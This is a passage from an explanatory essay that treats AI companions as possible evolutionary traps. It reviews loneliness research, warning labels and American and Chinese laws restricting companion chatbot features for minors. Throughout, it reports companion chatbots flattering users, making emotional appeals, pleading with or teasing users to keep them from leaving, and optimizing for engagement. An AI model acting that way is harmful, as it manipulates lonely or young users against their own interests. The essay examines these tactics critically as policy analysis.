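The birthplace rule has a human parallel. Adults who grew up with human company may keep preferring it, which would protect them if AI companions turned out to be worse. Children who grow up confiding in an AI companion may keep preferring that instead. The rule works for birds because a bad nesting habitat produces few young to carry the preference for it forward, but children with a bad AI companion still grow up and can carry their preference into adulthood.

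Culture is more promising because people can learn from other people's mistakes. Someone who has been told that toads are poisonous doesn't have to eat one to find out. Kokko and Sutherland suggest that populations with learning and cultural transmission are more robust than those that rely on inherited preferences. But culture can also spread mistaken beliefs. If people blame AI companions for loneliness that had other causes, their warnings will put off some people who would have benefited.

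### Would companion users notice the cost?

If companions do harm some users, most of the harm would be survivable, so users would have many chances to learn. The other conditions for learning are harder to meet. Like the gannet, the user gets the reward first. A companion comforts someone within minutes, while a neglected friendship may take a year to end, and by then the person could just as easily blame a new job or the friend.

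A small average cost may be impossible for one person to detect. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations. Suppose that one user has the same benefit, and that their loneliness varies from day to day by one standard deviation. They compare *n* days with AI and *n* days without. The uncertainty in the difference is √(2/*n*), and the effect stands out clearly only if it is at least twice that:

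0.1 ≥ 2 × √(2/*n*), so *n* ≥ 800.

They would need 800 days of each, or more than four years in all, even if nothing else in their life changed. An experiment with hundreds of people can detect the same effect in two weeks. This is one thing culture can do that personal experience can't, if somebody runs the experiments and people believe the results.

People do learn when they can see the harm, as Liang and colleagues' shoppers did once they saw what they had bought. The British trial found that people's enjoyment of friendly chatbots faded, but that is a less useful warning because it doesn't show them how the chatbot has affected anything else.

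There is a further difficulty if the better option is one that people have stopped trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evening with a companion is always worth 0.5. A new acquaintance has a 20% chance of being good company, worth 1 an evening, and is otherwise worth nothing, and one meeting is enough to find out. Over *T* evenings, meeting the acquaintance is the better plan when

0.2*T* + 0.8 × 0.5 × (*T* − 1) > 0.5*T*,

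which is true whenever *T* is more than 4. It is worth trying people even though the average acquaintance is worth less than half as much as the companion, because one can go back to the companion after a bad evening. But if the first meeting is frightening enough, a person may never try, and will learn nothing about what they are missing.

### Literacy, labels and reminders

Teaching people how chatbots work might make the harm easier to recognize. In 2025 Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to using it, partly because it seemed magical to them. This suggests that knowledge could make companions less alluring, but the research mostly compared people who already differed in how much they knew, so it is weak evidence for the effect of teaching them. Knowledge also may not be enough, since Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary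 had watched him build the chatbot ELIZA and still wanted privacy when she used it.

Reminders that the user is talking to a machine, which some laws now require, have a more basic weakness, because most companion users probably know this already. Text can also affect people just as much when they accept that a machine wrote it. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed Americans policy arguments written by AI, telling some that the author was an AI and others that it was a human expert. Most believed what they were told, but the label made no significant difference to how far the arguments changed their minds. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery made people surer that they were right even after the researchers controlled for whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI.

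Character.AI displayed a notice above its conversations that everything its characters said was made up. The notice was there throughout the months that Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, talked to one character before he died by suicide in 2024. The New York Times reported that he knew the character wasn't a real person. His case shows that someone can understand such a notice and remain deeply attached, though a single case can't show how other users respond to it.

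The British trial tested a month with a cold chatbot, which is only a rough substitute for testing a month of reminders. Chatbots that avoided claiming feelings or experiences did not detectably improve people's emotional or social health compared with friendlier ones, and the coldest version left more people feeling worse about it after a goodbye. That harm was mild, but the participants were ordinary adults. Someone who confides in a chatbot because nobody else will listen might be hurt much more by a reminder, during a bad night, that nobody is listening.

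Animals stop reacting to a signal that keeps appearing when nothing important follows, and people probably do the same with a notice that appears every few hours. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes a better warning, a signal to bears that a train is coming. It helps because it predicts a particular danger in time for the bear to move. The nearest equivalent for companions would be a warning about a specific tactic. De Freitas's research found that a teaser at the end of a conversation was less effective when people saw it as manipulative, so teaching users what a teaser is may help.

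Asking people to notice when they stop enjoying themselves seems less promising. British bookmakers long used the slogan "When the fun stops, stop", and in 2022 Philip Newall and colleagues found no evidence that it reduced online gambling.

### Cutting back

Users can also limit their use before they feel any harm. In a 2022 study of about 2,000 American smartphone users, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song found that people who could set their own daily limits spent about 16% less time on social media and similar apps over three months. People the researchers paid to cut back for a few weeks still used the apps less after the payments stopped, so some of their earlier use was evidently habit.

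A companion may be harder to limit than a news feed, since it can generate pleas to stay when a user tries to leave. Zhao and colleagues' participants had an easier task, because few of them used AI for company and the researchers paid them to stop using it. Some also tried the alternative, turning to relatives and colleagues instead of AI.

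## Beach lighting and chatbot laws: changing the cue or closing access

Warnings and self-imposed limits leave each user to resist an AI companion alone. Wildlife managers can't warn turtles about street lamps, so they change the lamps. Several American states have begun to do something similar for children by regulating how chatbots may behave or who may use them.

### Four ways to disarm a trap

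Robertson and Blumstein divide the remedies for evolutionary traps into four kinds.

| Remedy | Animal example |
|---|---|
| Make the trap less attractive | Shielding or recolouring beachfront lamps that attract turtle hatchlings |
| Restrict access to it | Netting fish ponds where grebes settle but can't feed their chicks, because the fish are too big |
| Reduce its harm | Closing some fishing grounds, so that penguins find more food in waters they already prefer |
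| Make the alternatives more attractive | Putting lamps at the foot of a bridge, so that mayflies stay near the river |

Florida's beach lighting is the best-known case. Artificial light attracts hatchlings inland and deters females from laying eggs on otherwise suitable beaches. Since the early 2000s, the state's wildlife commission has promoted lamps with longer wavelengths, which turtles see poorly, and fittings that keep the light low and pointing down. More than 83 coastal municipalities have adopted its recommendations, and the power company has refitted over 1,000 street lights.

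Green turtle nests in Florida have increased a hundredfold, but Robertson and Blumstein credit this to both lighting changes and other conservation efforts. The lighting changes may explain only a small part of the increase, because green turtles take decades to mature and most of the females nesting when researchers reported it in 2014 had hatched before those changes. Protection from hunting and fishing nets probably did more. Some local lighting rules also have loopholes, and some property owners are hard to persuade.

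The evidence from solar panels is more direct because researchers tested the remedy by itself. Adding a white grid removed nearly all of the panels' attraction for three families of insects. Anti-reflective coatings had a weaker effect.

Restricting access can also work. Endangered bark beetles lay eggs in piles of timber that later go to the sawmill, and storing the timber away from the beetles would raise their breeding success by an estimated 5% to 23%. But reducing harm may not be enough by itself. Experimental fishing closures raised the growth rate of South Africa's penguin population by up to 1% a year, but the population had been shrinking by 5.6% a year.

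The bridge lamps attract the mayflies and keep them where their eggs can survive. The road itself remains just as attractive to them.

Robertson and Blumstein advise managers to confirm that a trap exists before trying to remove it, and then to test the remedy in the field. No state had proof that companions are traps when it passed its law. But lawmakers were also responding to suicides and sexual content, which are good reasons to act whether or not companions are traps.

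### New York's twelve restricted features

On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that will restrict how chatbots behave with people under 18 from 1 January 2027. The law's text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve features. Most concern a chatbot's appeal, and the rest concern direct harm.

| Restricted feature | Type of remedy |
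|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character | Less attractive |
| Claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority | Less attractive |
| Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals | Less attractive |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Less attractive |
| Raising the user's emotions without being asked | Less attractive |
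| Using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | Less attractive |
| Misleading minors about the fact that it is a machine without feelings | Less attractive |
| Any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general adds it by regulation | Less attractive |
| Promoting or assisting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Less harmful |
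| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help | Less harmful |
| Optimizing engagement in a way that overrides safety guardrails | Less harmful |
| Sexually explicit material | Less harmful |

The law covers almost any generative AI system that can hold a conversation, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as to companion apps. It exempts customer service bots, tools for a company's own staff, and research or technical assistants that can't discuss anything else.

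A company must check a user's age before offering any of these features. It can take users at their word only if they say they are minors. It must offer more than one way to check, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous, and it must delete the information immediately afterwards. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, compensation for damage, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

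Hochul said the law would keep minors away from "chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends", according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law does act on cues that seem to attract people, since several of the features it restricts resemble the relationship-seeking behaviour in Kirk and colleagues' British trial. People in that trial whose chatbots avoided this behaviour ended up less keen on AI companionship than the other participants, but no better off emotionally or socially. The participants were adults, and teenagers may respond differently, but the trial gives no reason to expect that a less relationship-seeking chatbot will make the average user less lonely.

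The case for restricting flattery is stronger because, in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery both attracted people and made them less willing to repair a quarrel.

The limit on memory has the weakest support. In two trials, a chatbot's memory of its users did little to make them like it more or feel closer to it. The restriction could also do harm. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been hurting herself, the law appears to prevent the chatbot from taking this into account on Tuesday.

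### Whether companies can replace a restricted cue

Florida homeowners gain nothing from attracting turtles, so they have no reason to replace one lamp that attracts turtles with another. But a company that sells AI companions loses money if its product becomes less appealing, so it will look for other ways to keep people talking.

How much a ban on one cue achieves depends on whether the cues' effects overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flattery alone adds five minutes to an average conversation, teasers alone add four, and both together add six. Banning flattery when both are in use then shortens conversations by only two minutes, because teasers alone still add four.

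The goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues tested show how this might happen. New York's law restricts emotional appeals, so it should cover a chatbot that pleads with someone not to leave. It is much less clear that it covers a teaser, the tactic that kept people longest. The attorney general might be able to add teasers to the list, but only after noticing that chatbots use them.

The restriction on engagement optimization addresses this only narrowly, because it applies only when engagement overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company could apparently keep training for longer conversations within those guardrails. A rule about what training may reward would be harder to evade, but it would also be harder for outsiders to check.

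The law's wording is also vague. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Read literally, it might stop a chatbot from playing Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson or telling a pupil which of two essay titles it prefers.

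### California's two laws

California's first companion law, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to identify a chatbot as AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break. These measures do little to change what makes a companion attractive, and the evidence that reminders help is poor.

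An early draft went further, with a requirement that the final law left out. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it, companies would have had to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Unpredictable rewards can make animals slow to abandon a bad option, so the requirement would have addressed a plausible cause of persistent use.

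In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a more ambitious law, SB 1119. The full text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| | SB 243 | SB 1119 | New York's new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery of minors | No limit | No excessive praise or flattery | None allowed |
| Relationships with minors | No limit | No romance, claims of special understanding or encouragement to rely on it emotionally | No claimed personal relationship |
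| Memory | No limit | Off by default, with some exceptions | No health or personal details from earlier sessions |
| Time | Reminder every three hours | One hour at a time and two hours a day, unless a parent changes this | No limit |
| Age | Extra rules only for known minors | Determine age or protect everyone | Check age before offering restricted features |
| Who can sue | Injured users | Public prosecutors and harmed children or their parents | Attorney general |

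California's version requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent flattery and the other restricted behaviour. Its restriction on memory is narrower, since a company may still use information necessary for a child's safety. But it covers more tactics for keeping users. A chatbot may not discourage a child from taking breaks, suggest that they need to return often, or ask for purchases to maintain the relationship.

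The time limits restrict access without closing it. A company can't get around them by finding a new cue, because a two-hour limit applies whether flattery or curiosity keeps the child talking. If companions do harm mainly by taking time away from friends, a limit addresses that directly. But each limit covers only one company's chatbots, so a child could spend two hours on one app and then open another company's.

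California also appears to be dropping its three-hour reminders six months before the replacements arrive. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that SB 1119 replaces the older protections for minors and takes effect on 1 January 2027, but that most of the new duties begin on 1 July.

SB 1119 requires companies to assess risks to children and undergo independent audits, but companies with revenue below $500 million don't need an audit until 2032. Chai, which reported revenue of more than $100 million a year, may therefore not need one until then. The auditors will check whether a company has followed its safety policies and documented how it tested them. Neither state requires companies to measure whether children become lonelier or see their friends less, although that information is needed to tell whether the remedy works.

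California has also considered closing children's access to some companions. A 2025 bill would have barred companies from offering children any companion that could foreseeably engage in certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm, according to California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Governor Newsom vetoed it because he thought such broad restrictions might unintentionally amount to a ban on minors using these tools.

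### Other states and China

Connecticut has since adopted much the same approach as the bill that Newsom vetoed. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares Connecticut's companion law with those of 11 other states, as they stood just before the latest laws in New York and California. All 12 states require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Washington forbids chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, while several other states forbid this only with minors.

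Most of the laws also restrict manipulative practices aimed at minors, such as offering them points for using the chatbot or discouraging them from seeking help from adults. These rules usually apply only when a company knows or should know that a user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia require companies to estimate users' ages, though Georgia requires this only where the risk of access to sexually explicit content justifies it.

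State laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. Most apply only to chatbots that seem human and can sustain a relationship, but five cover almost any chatbot that simulates conversation. The broader definition makes more sense on the evidence so far, because most people in the British trial who had used AI for companionship turned to general chatbots. More variation is likely, because Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states during the year.

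American laws mostly protect minors, while China has proposed rules that also apply to adults. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft would ban companies from designing these services to replace social contact or create dependence. Companies would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and get a guardian's consent before a minor uses an emotional companion.

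A ban on designing for dependence addresses the cause more directly than a list of forbidden phrases, although a company's goals are hard to prove. The draft would also prohibit companions from obstructing users who want to leave, which could cover both pleading and teasers, however they were worded.

### What happened when Character.AI closed its chats to minors

Character.AI provides the largest test so far of restricting access. In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It first limited these conversations to two hours a day, then lowered the limit to zero by 25 November. Teenagers could still make videos and interactive stories with the characters,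 according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

It is hard to say whether this worked, because neither the company nor outside researchers appear to have published figures on where the teenagers went. Some probably never left. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young users, describes the age rules as weakly enforced and easy to evade with a false birth date, but its evidence that minors still get in is anecdotal and comes partly from how much young people post about the characters on TikTok.

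Users who lost access reacted in different ways. *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat* quotes one self-described teenager who was angry about the ban "but also so happy because now I can do other things". This person hoped that an addiction might finally be over, which suggests that the time spent on the site had not reflected a settled preference. But *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* describes some users who lost something that had helped them cope when an age restriction took effect. They wanted time to adjust and something to replace it.

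The ban also ended uses that had little to do with loneliness. Researchers who studied young people's chats write in Child Magazines' *How do teens really use AI companions?* that it stopped creative and playful experiments along with risky conversations.

Restricting access helps an animal only if it then chooses something better. A bark beetle that can't reach the timber pile may find dead wood in the forest. A teenager who can't use Character.AI may open ChatGPT, which teenagers can still use. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version for them with stronger content filters, according to *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026).

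The balance can be worked out with the same invented numbers as before, in which good human company has a benefit of 1, a companion 0.2 and being alone 0. Let *f* be the share of banned users who find good human company and *n* the share who end up with nobody. The rest switch to a similar chatbot and are no better or worse off. The average change in benefit is

0.8*f* − 0.2*n*,

which is positive when *f* is more than a quarter of *n*. If 70 out of 100 teenagers switch to another chatbot and 24 end up alone, the ban breaks even when the other six find good company. Every extra success counts for a lot, but the average hides the 24 who have lost something. If the companion had been worse than being alone, as it may be for a few users, nobody would be worse off without it.

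Character.AI could have studied the effects of its ban on chats for under-18s by surveying users aged 17 and 18 before and after November 2025. The two groups are much alike, but only the 17-year-olds lost access. The survey could have compared changes in their loneliness, time with friends and use of other chatbots.

### People with no alternative

Animals that have no better option are not in a trap, but Robertson and Blumstein still advise managers to improve the animals' current option, provide a better one, or move the animals to where a better one exists. By this reasoning, closing access is the riskiest remedy for an isolated teenager, because it takes away the companion without providing anything else.

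Changing the chatbot's behaviour is gentler than closing access. New York's law lets a chatbot respond directly when a user raises a feeling, so a lonely 15-year-old can still tell it about a terrible day and get a sympathetic answer. But the chatbot can't claim to be a friend or ask the next day how things are going. That loss may be small for a teenager with friends and larger for one whom nobody else asks, but no trial has compared chatbots with and without these behaviours among isolated teenagers.

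Strict rules may also lead companies to exclude minors even when the law doesn't require it. Eichen and Leong point out that a company in California can avoid most of SB 1119 by barring them. It then has to check ages and explain publicly how it does so, but needs no parental controls, child safety policy or audits. For a small company, turning children away may well be cheaper than making its chatbot suitable for them.

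### Expression, privacy and adult choice

Technology companies object to several of these laws. In *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, Kyle Sepe (2026) of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, opposed New York's bill, arguing that its vague definitions would discourage companies from offering useful AI to young people. Sepe also proposed limiting the bill to children under 13 so that it would not restrict teenagers' access to information. The objection about definitions has some merit, since a company facing penalties of $25,000 per violation will probably avoid anything that might violate the law. The proposed age limit would exclude most of the minors who use companions for emotional support.

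The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier draft covered tutoring tools and coding assistants, which don't pose the dangers of companions. The final law exempts some specialized tools, but only if they can't respond on other topics, so a homework helper that can also chat about football may still be covered.

In the United States, these laws may also face free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. In a 2025 ruling in the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, a federal judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat Character.AI's output as speech, but allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. A ban on helping someone commit suicide should be much easier to defend than a ban on a chatbot expressing opinions.

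The privacy problem affects adults too, because a company can't identify minors without checking everyone else. In California, phones and app stores will pass on a user's age bracket, which reveals little. Website users may have to show identification or let a system estimate their age from their face. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* left a platform that asked for a face check because they feared being hacked or identified. People who confide in a chatbot because they can't tell anyone else may be especially unwilling to prove who they are.

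In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans are ineffective ideas borrowed from social media laws. Ambrose, who works for a technology policy think tank, prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. These measures would intrude less on adults, but parental controls help least when parents are absent or are part of what the child needs to talk about.

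New York and California both let adults choose warm or flattering companions once they prove their age. A company in California can also skip the age check and give everyone the children's version. Adults who don't prove their age would then have the children's two-hour daily limit. This protects minors whom an age check would miss, but it makes adults with few other people to talk to choose between privacy and companionship.

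### Making human company easier to find

None of the American laws described here does much to make human company more attractive or easier to find. Unlike the other remedies, doing so doesn't depend on knowing which cue makes an AI companion appealing, and it helps lonely people even if AI companions turn out not to be traps.

Li, Dunn and colleagues reduced loneliness among new students by pairing them to text each other, and telephone calls can help older people in a similar way. In 2020 Maninder Kahlon and colleagues randomly assigned 240 clients of a Texas meal delivery charity to receive either regular calls or none. The callers, aged 17 to 23 and briefly trained in empathetic conversation, rang daily for the first five days, after which clients could choose fewer calls. After four weeks, loneliness had fallen 1.1 points more on a 3-to-9 scale in the group that received calls. This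 moderate effect is encouraging because many of the clients lived alone. But the trial took place during the pandemic, when other company was unusually scarce, and the researchers did not test whether the benefit lasted after the calls stopped.

More chances to meet people may not be enough. In the randomized trials that Christopher Masi and colleagues reviewed in 2011, programmes reduced loneliness by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations. Programmes that mainly created opportunities for contact had almost no effect. Those that helped people question their negative beliefs about others reduced loneliness by about 0.6 standard deviations, although only four trials tested this.

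This makes sense if lonely people undervalue the company already available to them. A new social club does little for someone who expects everyone there to be unfriendly. In 2025 Rui Pei, Jamil Zaki and colleagues reported that university students thought their peers were less empathetic than those peers said they were. Students who saw their peers this way took fewer social risks and became more isolated over time. In two field experiments, the researchers showed students what their peers had said about their own empathy and encouraged them to approach others. Months later, these students had larger social networks.

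The bridge lamps work in roughly the same way, by making a good option easier for the animal to recognize. One advantage of the human version is that the information can be true. It also doesn't require anyone to give up a chatbot, so people with nobody else would lose nothing while they looked for company.

The main difficulty is supplying enough human company. One AI companion can talk to millions of people at any hour, while a volunteer can make only a limited number of calls and may stop after a month. These trials show that arranged human company can reduce loneliness, but they didn't also offer participants an AI companion, so they can't show how many people would choose the human.
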